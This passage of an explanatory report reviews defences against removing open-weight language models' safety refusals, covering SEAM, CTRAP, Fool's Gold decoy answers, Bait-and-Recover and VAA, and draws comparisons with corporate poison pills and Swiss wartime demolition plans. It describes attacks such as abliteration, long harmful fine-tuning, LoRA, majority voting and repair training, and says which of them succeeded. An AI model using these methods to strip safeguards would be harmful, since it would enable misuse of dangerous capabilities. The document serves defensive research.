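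A more visible drawback of SDD is that it answers harmful requests with irrelevant text. If the model misclassifies an innocent question as harmful, the user could get a biography or a recipe with no explanation. Chen and colleagues made a version that gives a refusal before the irrelevant answer. They report that it resists attacks about as well as the original, but acknowledge that people don't normally refuse requests this way.

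None of the papers tests the effect on users who need to train on harmful material for legitimate work. A security company might want to train a model to write attacks on its clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses. Its training data could be identical to an attacker's. SEAM would have the same effect on both, because the effect of a training step depends on the data and the weights, not the user's purpose.

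## Models trained to give wrong answers once their refusals are removed

The attack that defeated SEAM, known as abliteration, directly removes a model's refusals by editing its weights. It can take only a few minutes and leaves most of the model's other abilities intact. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

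In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026), of Microsoft, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals and tries to make the resulting model less useful to them. The released model refuses dangerous requests as usual. If someone removes its refusals, it answers fluently and confidently but often gets a critical detail wrong. Russinovich wants enough answers to be wrong, with no sign of which ones, that an attacker can't rely on any of them.

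### Training two behaviours into one set of weights

Russinovich collected dangerous chemical and biological requests from publicly available safety tests and kept those that the original model always refused. He then removed the refusals from a copy of the model, recorded its answers to these requests, and kept the competent ones. The same copy turned each of these answers into a decoy by making one essential detail false and leaving the rest unchanged, including the tone and layout.

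The training program simulates abliteration while it adjusts the weights, much as CTRAP simulates harmful fine-tuning. In the first stage it minimises

L = L_decoy(attacked model) + L_refuse(released model) + 2 · L_KL(released model)

The first term falls as the attacked model becomes more likely to write the decoys. The second keeps the released model refusing as the original did, and the third penalises it for answering harmless requests differently from the original. All three act on the same weights, so training has to find weights that make the model behave normally as released and write the decoys after the edit.

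This stage lasts only 300 steps, and afterwards the attacked model still gives many correct answers because it hasn't lost the knowledge behind them. The second stage runs for up to eight rounds. In each round, the program attacks the current model, draws 16 answers to each request and has GPT-4.1 judge them. It then trains the attacked model to favour its own flawed answers over its usable ones. The program leaves out flawed answers whose wording reveals the flaw, since training on those would teach the model to mark its errors.

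In a simpler experiment, Russinovich tested whether training can tie a behaviour to the attacked state at all. He taught two versions of Qwen3-14B to begin their replies to certain prompts with a harmless marker, one under a simulated attack and the other through ordinary training. He then removed the refusals from both.

| Training | Chance of the marker before the attack | Chance of the marker after the attack |
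|---|---|---|
| With a simulated attack | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary | 78.31% | 0.14% |

Both versions had the same constraints on their refusals and ordinary behaviour, so the simulated attack accounts for the difference. But a fixed marker is much easier to learn than a convincing false answer to a question the model has never seen.

### Results on eight models

Russinovich trained the full defence into eight models, ran a new attack on each, and tested them with dangerous requests that weren't used in training. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer counted as fatally flawed if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why.

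| Model | Fatally flawed answers after the attack, undefended | Fatally flawed answers after the attack, with Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |

All eight models except Qwen3.5-9B met the criteria he had set in advance, which included fatal flaws in at least 40% of answers. In those seven, between 51% and 90% of answers had fatal flaws, which is 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the undefended models. The increase was smallest in gpt-oss-20b, which already got almost half its answers wrong without the defence.

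These figures probably overstate the effect. A specialist who reviewed a sample of GPT-4.1's verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws it had reported, but also found many it had missed, mostly in the undefended models' answers. Russinovich estimates that correcting for the missed flaws would roughly halve the gains.

The defence also does nothing if an attacker gets round the refusals without editing the weights. Trick prompts worked on the defended Qwen3-14B about 98% of the time, and 19% of the resulting answers had fatal flaws, about the same share as for the original model.

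### What repeated sampling recovered

An attacker who doesn't trust one answer can ask for many and keep the most common value for each detail. Suppose the correct value for some detail appears in 30% of the answers, and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong values. The attacker gets the correct value, because each wrong one appears in only 7% of the answers. If half of all the answers share the same wrong value, the attacker gets that one instead. The decoys for any one request are therefore all designed to give the same false value.

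Russinovich took 64 answers to each of 24 requests and counted how often voting across them got every essential detail right. Voting succeeded for two requests (8.3%) on the defended Qwen3-14B, compared with 18 on the undefended version. It succeeded for six (25%) on Gemma-4-31B and fifteen (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B passed the main test, but an attacker who collected many answers could still recover the correct details for most requests. On four of the other models, the voting test was too unreliable to give a firm figure.

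A cautious attacker might accept only results with a decisive vote. On Qwen3.5-27B, this left 13 procedures, all correct. On Qwen3-14B, where Russinovich extended the test to 74 requests, it left 15, of which ten contained a false critical detail. On the undefended version, answers accepted under the same rule were correct 98% of the time. Voting on the defended Qwen3-14B therefore gave the attacker a reason to trust false answers.

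Asking another AI model to pick the best of four answers didn't help much either. On Qwen3-14B, methods that chose an answer without knowing the right one succeeded for at most 18% of requests.

### What further training repaired

An attacker could also try to train the errors away. Russinovich first fine-tuned the attacked Qwen3-14B on correct answers to harmless questions, to test whether general accuracy would carry over to dangerous ones. He then tried 100 answers to dangerous requests from an unrelated model whose refusals had already been removed. The starting figures for these tests differ slightly from those in the main results.

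| Attacked Qwen3-14B | Fatally flawed answers | Essential details stated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.4% | 51.6% |
| Defended, no repair | 83.4% | 16.3% |
| Defended, 300 steps on harmless data | 60.3% | 15.6% |
| Defended, 3,000 steps on harmless data | 42.4% | 16.0% |
| Defended, trained on another model's dangerous answers | 29.5% | 38.0% |

Training on the harmless data halved the fatal flaws, but the model got no more details right than before. It had replaced specific wrong values with vague statements and omissions, which are less misleading but no more useful to an attacker. The training also made it less accurate on ordinary questions about laboratory protocols. The share of fatal flaws was still falling after 3,000 steps, so nobody knows what a much longer repair would do.

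Training on the other model's answers restored correct details, though not to the undefended level. When Russinovich gave the undefended model the same training, it reached almost the same share of correct details, 37.9%, which suggests that the information came from the new data rather than from anything the defence had hidden. Training on deliberately falsified versions of those answers repaired nothing. The attacker therefore needs a source of mostly correct answers, and an attacker who has one needs the defended model much less.

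### Hidden errors and visible collapse

An attacker can see at once that a model defended with SEAM or CTRAP has collapsed, and can try gentler settings on fresh copies until the replies read well. Each failed attempt takes little effort and helps with the next one.

Fool's Gold removes that guidance. In one test, Russinovich attacked Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning that rewarded detailed, compliant answers. The attack went very well by that measure, and the defended model scored higher than the undefended one had at the start, but more than half of its answers still had fatal flaws. The decoys were detailed and compliant, so the training reinforced them.

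In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared seven defences against abliteration and found that some looked safe only because the model had stopped working properly. One defended version of Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of almost zero but answered the question it was asked only 17% of the time. They therefore also measured whether replies were coherent and direct, which would expose a collapsed model. A model trained with Fool's Gold should still do well on these measures because its false answers are fluent and on topic, so anyone testing it has to check the facts. When Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers, none lost a mark, even under a set of expert-written marking criteria.

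Hidden errors can deter only attackers who know about them, so the deception must still work after defenders announce it. Evidence from software is encouraging. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, planted harmless but vulnerable-looking code in real programs and set AI agents to search them for security flaws. Checking a suspected flaw took an agent about eleven times as long as thinking of one, so the decoys used up much of its budget, and the agents found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws. An agent warned that there might be decoys changed its strategy but still found 37% fewer real flaws than an agent given the same warning and no decoys.

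Deception can mislead human attackers too. In *The Moonraker Study* (2020), a controlled experiment, deception on a computer network stopped participants from completing a data-theft task and left them more confused. Neither experiment involved false answers from a language model, but both support the idea that decoys waste an attacker's effort when checking takes a lot of work.

### Attackers who can check the answers

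Fool's Gold is much weaker against someone who can tell a correct detail from a false one. Russinovich modelled an attacker who could check any value the model gave but couldn't supply a missing one. Again the attacker took 64 answers from Qwen3-14B and accepted only decisive results. The attacker got a fully correct procedure for 4% of requests with no checking, 16% when able to check half the details, and 42% when able to check them all. The last figure was no higher partly because a fifth of the details weren't correct in any of the 64 answers, so checking couldn't recover them.

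An attacker with access to the weights can also look for signs of error inside the model. A detector given enough answers already marked as right or wrong could filter out flawed ones, but it kept only about one answer in eight and couldn't fill in what was missing.

Answers are harder to check in some subjects than in others. Russinovich designed the defence for chemistry and biology, where testing a procedure takes materials, time and skill, and a failed attempt may be dangerous or attract attention. Software is easier to check because an attacker can run a program and see whether it works. Zhang and colleagues found that checking took up about three-quarters of their agents' time, but a machine can do it unattended and try again after each failure. Hidden errors would therefore probably protect less well against hacking, where open-weight models already cause concern.

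### When a wrong answer does harm

A false detail can stop a procedure from working and still make an accident more likely. Russinovich had reviewers check 448 answers from attacked models for this risk. They judged that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers that undefended models gave by chance. An accident could also injure the attacker's neighbours or family. The defence may still prevent more harm than it causes, because an undefended model would often give a correct answer, but Russinovich accepts that he can't yet guarantee that decoys will fail safely.

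Not everyone who uses these models is an attacker. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traced 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed and 8,164 compressed copies of them, many made by other people. It also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended such models. A quarter of the applications were explicitly malicious, and the rest could serve good or bad purposes. The full set included many general chatbots and document-processing tools. Some applications ran as bots on the messaging service Telegram, where users may not know which model is answering.

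People can also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A researcher quoted by Michigan Public suggests that police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks. If that model contained Fool's Gold, they might prepare for the wrong thing. An industrial safety officer who asked how a dangerous reaction starts could also be misled.

On Qwen3-14B, the errors also spread beyond the subjects used in training to answers about other kinds of harm that involve step-by-step procedures. Ordinary laboratory questions were mostly unaffected, but gpt-oss-20b gave a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often even before anyone attacked it, which affects people who downloaded the official model and changed nothing.

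Russinovich has not released any of the defended models. He says a developer who released one would need to warn users that altered copies may state falsehoods confidently, and to give those copies some traceable sign of their origin. A warning on the original download page probably wouldn't reach someone who talks to a Telegram bot built on a copy of a copy. The developer also couldn't release the same model without the defence, since attackers would use that version.

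### Misleading the attacker's measurements

Bait-and-Recover, another defence from September 2026, tries to preserve the model's refusals, so it avoids the danger of false answers. Abliteration starts by measuring how a model's internal signals differ between harmful and harmless requests. Bait-and-Recover adds a small component, the bait, that distorts those signals at the points where attackers usually measure them. A second component in the next layer removes the distortion, so the model's replies hardly change. An attacker who relies on the distorted measurements edits the wrong part of the signal, and the model keeps most of its refusals.

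Its developers tested the defence on four models with an automated tool that tried 200 edits per search and kept the most effective. When the tool could make only small changes to a model's ordinary behaviour, its best edits left undefended models refusing an average of 16% of harmful requests and defended models refusing 72%. When the developers allowed much larger changes, these averages fell to 4% and 54%. An attacker can therefore remove more refusals by accepting more disruption to the model, so this defence slightly resembles self-degrading ones. Before any edits, the defence lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge exam by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

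The protection varied, and under the looser limit the defended Qwen3-8B still refused only 33% of harmful requests. The tests also covered only attacks that compare average signals. Brugere and colleagues describe newer attacks that use the full spread of the signals or remove several directions at once, but Bait-and-Recover appeared too late for them to include it in their comparison. Its developers don't claim that it stops harmful fine-tuning, which can overwrite refusals without measuring them first.

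## When the threat of lost value deters an attacker

A defence can work without deterring anyone. A self-degrading model may collapse even if the attacker never knew about the defence, and Selectica's pill halved Trilogy's stake only because Trilogy bought the shares anyway. Deterrence happens earlier, when someone considers an attack and decides against it. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist who studied nuclear strategy, made this distinction around 1960. Yamashita quotes him in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* as writing that deterrence works on an enemy's "intentions", while defence reduces the enemy's "capability" to do damage.

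### Denial and punishment

Snyder described two ways to deter an attacker. In deterrence by denial, the defender convinces the attacker that it will probably fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens losses greater than anything the attacker could gain. During the Cold War, troops who could hold their ground in Western Europe provided denial, and American nuclear weapons provided punishment. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) still uses these categories, although Snyder did not think they could be fully separated. An army that blocks an invasion also inflicts losses on the invaders, and The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) counts the fear of those losses as part of denial.

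A poison pill mainly punishes the bidder, which loses part of the money it has already invested. It also denies the bidder control by shrinking its share of the votes.

Bull-Dog Sauce paid Steel Partners for the dilution, which removed the punishment and left only denial. The Japanese advisory group in effect objected to this.

SEAM and CTRAP mostly deny attackers a usable model rather than punish them, because an attacker who ruins a copy loses only some computing time and effort. Fool's Gold adds some punishment, because an attacker who acts on a false answer may waste materials or get hurt. Only attackers who trust the answer enough to use it risk that loss.

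### A calculation for one attempt

An attacker with a single chance at a prize should go ahead if

pV − c − (1 − p)L > A

V is the value of a working prize, such as control of a company or a capable model that complies with harmful requests. The chance of getting it is p, the cost of trying is c, and L is what the attacker loses if the defence takes effect. A is the value of the attacker's best alternative. Denial lowers p and punishment raises L. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) separates the two in much the same way.

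Suppose V is 100, p is 0.05, c is 1 and A is 0. If the attacker stands to lose 60, the left side comes to 5 − 1 − 57 = −53, and the attacker stays away. If the attacker has nothing to lose, it comes to 5 − 1 = 4, and the attack is worth trying.

The defence stops 95% of attempts in both cases, so the attacker's decision depends entirely on L, the loss from a failed attempt. With L at 0, the attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 1%, so a defence that only denies has to stop at least 99 attempts in 100 to deter this attacker. With L at 60, the threshold rises to about 38%, and the defence can let more than a third of attempts succeed and still deter the attacker. A much smaller loss is enough when the defence stops 95% of attempts, since L then only has to be just over 4.

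The same arithmetic helps explain Trilogy's behaviour. Trilogy risked about $500,000 to gain $5 million in cash, which made sense if it thought it had more than a 9% chance of getting the money, ignoring legal costs and alternatives.

The formula resembles one by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita uses for the Cold War. In George's version, deterrence is likely to succeed when

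p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

His p is the chance of retaliation, so it corresponds to 1 − p above. C is the attacker's costs, R is the expected damage, and B is the benefit. The two formulas agree if L includes both C and R, and if c and A are zero. A government weighing a nuclear war could reasonably ignore c, the cost of trying, and A, the value of its next-best option, because the possible damage was so much larger. For someone who has downloaded a free model, L is close to zero, so c and A matter a great deal.

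In both formulas, the attacker knows the odds and calculates from them. Real attackers have to guess the odds, so a defender has to influence what they believe as well as what would actually happen to them.

### Making the threat believable

Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it, which gives the other side a reason to doubt it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) examined this problem in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He argued that a bargainer can gain power by giving up freedom of choice, provided that the sacrifice is irreversible and the other side can see it.

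Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The seller could defeat this trick by finding the third party and offering a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling explained that most contracts of this kind create a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost", since one person's loss is another's gain, and everyone involved can agree to cancel. A poison pill is also a transfer, and boards do cancel it when a bidder offers enough. Schelling added that a buyer who made bets with many people would be harder to release. PeopleSoft was roughly in that position because it had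 promised refunds to many customers.

Snyder found that deterrence by punishment threatens more damage than deterrence by denial, but the defender is less likely to carry it out. Retaliating with nuclear weapons risks a nuclear attack in return, so a country may decide at the last moment that it isn't worth it.

Both defences compared here largely avoid this problem. Once a bidder triggers a pill, the other shareholders profit by exercising their rights. The developer of a self-degrading model has already built the response into the weights, so nobody has to decide whether to carry it out. Schelling's closest example is a person who openly carries explosives that will certainly go off if anyone attacks. He thought this would deter an assailant better than explosives the carrier could choose not to detonate.

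But those explosives would also kill the assailant, whereas a self-degrading model destroys only itself. The developer is therefore firmly committed to a threat that would barely hurt the attacker.

### Which attackers would give up

The threat of lost value deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about the defence, believes it will take effect, cares about the loss and wants the asset intact. Attackers differ widely in how far they meet these conditions.

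| Attacker | Knows about the defence? | Believes it will take effect? | Cares about the loss? | Wants the asset intact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking bidder facing a pill | Yes | Usually | Yes, if its stake is large | Yes |
| Casual misuser of a model | Often not | Perhaps | Has little to lose | Yes |
| Well-funded state seeking a model | Probably | Only after testing it | Hardly | Yes |
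| Vandal | Perhaps | May hope so | No | No |

A pill is very well suited to deterring a profit-seeking bidder, who has lawyers to read the plan, has a lot of money in the target's shares, and wants a business that still works. This may be why bidders almost never trigger a pill on purpose. Schelling had observed that threats more certain to be carried out need to be carried out less often.

A casual misuser might download a model out of curiosity or spite and run someone else's fine-tuning program. This person may never have read about the defence, and a threat, as Schelling points out, has no effect on someone who doesn't know of it. The defence can still work by denial, since the user gets gibberish and loses interest. Even a minor inconvenience is enough to put this person off if the prize is worth only 10 to them, because with the other figures as before and L at 0, the calculation gives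 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. However, many casual users download copies that someone more determined has already modified, so the defence has to stop that person first.

A well-funded state may value the prize far more. If V is 10,000, the attack is worth 442 even when L is 60, and 499 when L is 0. A pill takes more from a bidder with a larger stake, but the damage to a copied model is the same whoever caused it. The state can also afford to test many fine-tuning methods, which improves its chances. The formula from Henderson and colleagues uses the number of methods an attacker can try as a rough measure of its budget. A state that has a better model of its own might still leave this one alone, but not because the defence deterred it.

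A vandal wants to ruin the asset, so triggering the defence is a success. If the intact asset is worth nothing to the vandal and its destruction is worth 60, then V is 0, L is −60, and the attack is worth −1 + 57 = 56.

An attacker that wants to harm a company would gain little by triggering a standard pill, which would cost the attacker money and do the company little harm beyond some disruption. A scorched-earth defence suits such an attacker much better. A competitor could make a bid it didn't expect to win and frighten the directors into damaging the company themselves.

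Vandals who fine-tune their own copies of a self-degrading model ruin only those copies. To hurt someone else, they would have to slip harmful examples into that person's training data. SEAM held up well against such mixed data in its original paper's tests, but carefully chosen examples might do more damage.

### Switzerland's Alpine tunnels

Switzerland in the Second World War shows that whether a threat to destroy a prize deters an attacker can depend on who wants the prize. After France fell in 1940, the Swiss could not hope to defend their whole frontier. *The Swiss "War"*, a 1945 newspaper article, describes a policy of deterring invasion by making conquest "barren". It identifies the railways through the Gotthard and Simplon tunnels, which linked Germany and Italy, as the main object of any Axis attack.

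The retailer and politician Gottlieb Duttweiler proposed placing explosives in the Gotthard tunnel. According to the Swiss newspaper Tages-Anzeiger (2016), the plan would have cost 59 million francs, or about half a billion in today's money. The British refused to supply the explosives, and the Swiss dropped the plan. But the idea still reached Hitler, who thought Switzerland could not seriously resist an invasion but would probably blow up both tunnels.

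Hitler doubted that the Swiss could defend themselves, but he still expected them to destroy what he wanted to seize, whether or not they had carried out Duttweiler's plan. They may have made other, smaller preparations, so the threat was not necessarily a pure bluff.

It is harder to show that this belief saved the country. Swissinfo's *Fall of France saved Switzerland from Nazi invasion* reports on the historian Stefan Schäfer's study of Hitler's plans and credits events in France. The tunnels may have been one consideration among several.

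Germany would also have lost soldiers, equipment and time in an invasion, even a successful one, so c in the formula would have been large. If c rises from 1 to 10 in the earlier example, the attack is worth −5 even with L at 0, so spoiling the prize is enough to deter. People who fine-tune a small model face no comparable losses. The threat to ruin the model is therefore much weaker than the Swiss threat to block a tunnel, even if it is more certain to be carried out.

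By April 1945 German forces near the Simplon were planning to blow up the tunnel. Italian partisans attacked early on 22 April and burned the explosives stored at Varzo, on the Italian side. The Swiss secret service had already persuaded the sentries to defect, and nobody was hurt, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Wehrmacht planned to dynamite Simplon Tunnel* (2020). A threat to destroy the tunnel might have influenced German plans when Germany still wanted a working railway, but it would have been useless against troops who wanted the tunnel blocked.

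### Public, hidden and pretended defences

American companies describe their pills in public filings, so a bidder can look up the threshold and estimate the dilution. A secret pill wouldn't deter a bidder, who would cross the threshold and suffer the loss, and the board would have the expensive fight it wanted to avoid. The American Interest similarly argues that a vague trigger makes a military threat a weaker deterrent.

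A board can bluff about how long it will refuse to redeem a pill, though it can hardly pretend to have one, because the rights belong to shareholders and the terms are public. It may also mean what it says and later change its mind. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observes that nations have done both. A bidder can't easily tell a determined board from one that is holding out for a better price.

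A developer could hide a self-degrading defence, announce it without details, or publish exactly how it works. A hidden defence deters nobody, but attackers have less chance to plan around it. If the developer publishes the method, attackers know what they face and can look for gaps. Announcing the defence without the details is a compromise, similar to one Switzerland has used. BLDGBLOG's *Various Forms of Lithic Disguise* (2012) quotes a description of bridges, tunnels and roads that the Swiss had prepared for demolition. The official figure was 3,000 sites, though someone suggested to the writer that the true number was closer to twice that. Potential invaders could learn that the system existed without learning exactly what it covered.

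Announcing a model defence is less persuasive than filing a poison pill, because an attacker can't confirm the defence by looking at the numbers in the weights. Schelling noted that a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one, since an honest person can call on a doctor or show audited accounts. A developer could let independent researchers attack the model and publish the results. That would make the threat more credible, but any successful attack they reported would help other attackers.

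Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews research on crime and concludes that people's belief that they will be punished affects their behaviour more than anything else. This suggests that a developer without a defence could deter attackers for a while by convincingly claiming to have one. His review is weaker evidence about private fine-tuning, where an attacker who fails may face no penalty.

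A false claim that a model collapses under fine-tuning wouldn't be believed for long. Anyone could easily test it in private, and one person who fine-tuned the model successfully could tell everyone else. The claim might discourage people who were barely interested, but it would be least effective against those the developer most wanted to stop.

A false claim that altered copies contain hidden errors would be harder to expose. Undefended models make mistakes too, as gpt-oss-20b often did in Russinovich's tests, so a user who found a wrong detail would not know whether the developer had planted it. If a few developers used Fool's Gold, others without the defence might also benefit from attackers' suspicion, at least until someone tested their models systematically.

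The bluff could still backfire. Schelling warned that a bargainer who gives way may reveal an earlier commitment as a fraud, and will then struggle to make the next one believable. A developer caught inventing a defence could likewise be disbelieved even if its next model had a real one. Governments and honest users might also rely on the false claim when deciding whether a release was safe. Henderson and colleagues worry that even a genuine self-destruct mechanism could make people overconfident, and a fictitious one would give them the same confidence without any protection.

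## Whether an attacker can avoid or repair the damage to a model

An attacker might get past even a real self-degrading defence by changing the model without triggering the damage, by continuing to train it until it is both harmful and useful, or by ruining a copy and then restoring it. Researchers have tried all three. So far, avoiding the damage has worked best, and restoring a ruined model has hardly worked.

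### Changing the model without triggering the damage

SEAM's trap depends on harmful training, so it did almost nothing to stop abliteration, which edits the weights without such training. Wang and colleagues got a better result against abliteration by training the defended model on 500 more refusals written by GPT-5-mini. Each refusal explains in detail why the request is harmful before declining it. This spreads the refusal over many words, which makes it harder for an attacker to isolate and remove.

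The defence improved a lot for little work, but the edit still succeeded on 36% of prompts, down from 98%. Wang and colleagues report only the success rate for this version, so it is unclear whether the extra refusals made the model less useful or weakened the original trap.

In the later paper *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Russinovich, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) report further failures, saying they broke both SEAM and an older defence called TAR.

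Attempts to avoid SEAM while still training the model were much less successful. Wang and colleagues added random noise to every training step so that the model moved less directly towards harmful behaviour, but this made almost no difference. They also tried to undo the defence during the attack by rewarding the model for turning its harmful and benign gradients back towards each other. The harmfulness score never rose above 8.2 out of 100, and at the middle learning rates this method damaged the model's abilities more than an ordinary attack did.

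LoRA, a gentler kind of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Four versions of this attack avoided collapsing the SEAM model but did not get it to comply with harmful requests. Its harmfulness score stayed between 5 and 9, and its capability score stayed between 43 and 49, compared with 50.8 before the attack.

SEAM's known vulnerability is therefore to changes that don't involve harmful training, and a developer can't list all of those in advance. Takeover lawyers had the same problem when Goldsmith got round Crown Zellerbach's pill in 1985. They added flip-in rights to later plans, and a board can usually amend an existing plan until a bidder triggers it. A developer who learns of a gap can close it in the next model, but every copy of the current one will still have it.

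### Why the attacker moves last

An attacker who can't avoid the damage may be able to repair it with more training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker has an advantage here, because the developer has to finish the defence before release, and the attacker then sees the weights and decides how long to train. If the developer prepared for a thousand training steps, the attacker can run two thousand.

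Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Most use what they call anchoring, which is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. SDD, CTRAP and SEAM use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is meant to badly damage its other abilities when it does. Henderson and colleagues called their MLAC models self-destructing, but MLAC counts as anchoring because it keeps the model bad at the harmful task without damaging its other abilities.

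The survey also found that these defences prepare for an attack in only four basic ways, although one defence combines two of them.

| What the developer trains the model to do | Examples | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep refusing after small changes to its weights or internal signals | Vaccine, VAA | Make larger changes |
| Hold no useful information in its internal signals about harmful requests | RepNoise | Teach it new signals |
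| Refuse, or collapse, after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, CTRAP | Attack for longer than the simulation |
| Lose ordinary abilities as it learns harmful ones | SEAM, SDD | Train until the link between them weakens |

CTRAP and TAR look very different but share a formula. In both, the developer minimises

ℓ(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

where ℓ(θ) keeps the released weights θ safe and useful, θ′ is the weights after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer doesn't want to see there. TAR's penalty falls on a model that has learned to comply, and CTRAP's falls on a model that still works. Either way, the developer controls θ′ only for the attacks in the simulation. CTRAP simulates a single step.

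Zloczower and colleagues expect all of these defences to weaken in the same way, because nothing keeps the protection in place once the weights have moved far enough. They have not proved this, and protection can extend well beyond the training that produced it. For example, a model trained with MLAC against 16 simulated attack steps withstood 1,000. But that model was very small and had only one task to block, so experiments are needed to show how far protection extends in larger models.

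### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences, including SDD and CTRAP, on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 attacks, and ran the same attacks on the undefended models.

The attack was deliberately simple and included nothing designed to get round a particular defence, so a defence's failure could not be due to the attacker's ingenuity. It trained the model on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails in three passes, totalling 3,375 steps. The original tests of SDD used at most 100 harmful examples, and the main comparison for CTRAP used at most 500.

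The researchers measured the model 21 times during each attack. A separate judging model scored, from 0 to 1, how useful the attacked model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts would be to someone who meant harm. The researchers tested capability with 600 questions from the four tests that Wang and colleagues had used for SEAM.

All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than it was at release, by 0.372 on average. In most cases, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so the defences often caused little delay.

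All 72 models became more harmful, but that count includes increases as small as 0.022. The sizes of the increases and the changes in capability matter more. These are four of the results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
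| VAA on Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | 0.069 at most | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The CTRAP result is the strongest evidence against self-degrading models. Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, which should have triggered the collapse, but its capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker kept 87% of it. An attacker would probably accept that loss to get a model that complies with harmful requests.

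Adding CTRAP lowered Zephyr's capability score by 0.090, from 0.664, before anyone attacked the model. The attack lowered it by only another 0.073, so in this case the defence took more capability from honest users than the attack then removed from the attacker's copy.

SDD did no better on Llama-3.1-8B. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions of that model, including the SDD and CTRAP ones, had harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528.

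The best result came from VAA, an anchoring defence that gives extra safety training on the examples a model handles worst. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness below 0.07 in every measurement at every learning rate. But the defended model started with a capability of 0.425, about a third less than the undefended one, so the developer would have released a much weaker model. On Qwen3-8B, VAA behaved rather like a self-degrading defence, although it wasn't designed as one. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, while capability dropped by nearly half. CTRAP, which was designed to make the model collapse, left Zephyr mostly intact.

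### How far these results reach

The researchers ran each attack only once, although training results can vary by chance. They used one set of harmful examples and one way of training on them. They built the defended models themselves, mostly with the inventors' code. For SDD and three other defences, they chose the settings that gave the best balance of safety and capability, but for CTRAP they took the last version its training produced, and a more careful search might have found a better one. The capability measure is also small, and they had already used it to choose settings for some defences.

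Even VAA's success on Zephyr might not hold against a longer attack, since that test was also limited, to three passes through 9,000 examples. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM, which has the strongest published evidence of collapse, so their results don't show that it would fail in the same way.

The best evidence on how SEAM performs against long attacks comes from its inventors. They fine-tuned the defended Llama-2-7B on harmful data at much lower learning rates than usual, for up to 200 times as many steps as in their standard attack. Both scores here are out of 100.

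| Learning rate | Training steps | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 6.3 | 45.5 |
| 0.000001 | 12,500 | 9.9 | 39.2 |
| 0.000001 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 0.000005 | 2,500 | 9.7 | 40.5 |
| 0.000005 | 12,500 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| 0.000005 | 50,000 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The attacker couldn't avoid the damage by taking tiny steps, because enough of them still ruined the model, as expected from SEAM's design. This is a much better result for the defender than CTRAP's on Zephyr, which suggests that "self-degrading" methods vary widely in strength.

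SEAM's inventors ran this test themselves, on a single model. Two of the six results also came very close to 10, the score above which Wang and colleagues count a model as harmful. With the lowest learning rate, the model scored 9.9 at 12,500 steps and was completely ruined at 50,000. The paper gives no results in between, so harmfulness may have gone above 10 for a while before the model collapsed. A brief rise slightly above 10 would still leave SEAM far ahead of an undefended model, which scores nearly 80 after a standard attack.

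Wang and colleagues acknowledge a more serious gap. They tested attacks that teach harmful behaviour in general and left more targeted attacks to future research. An attacker who wants one specific harmful ability, and works to protect the model's other abilities, might need less training and so cause less damage.

### What outside testers find

Defences in this field have tended to do well in their inventors' tests but badly when other people test them. In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, calling it the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they considered.

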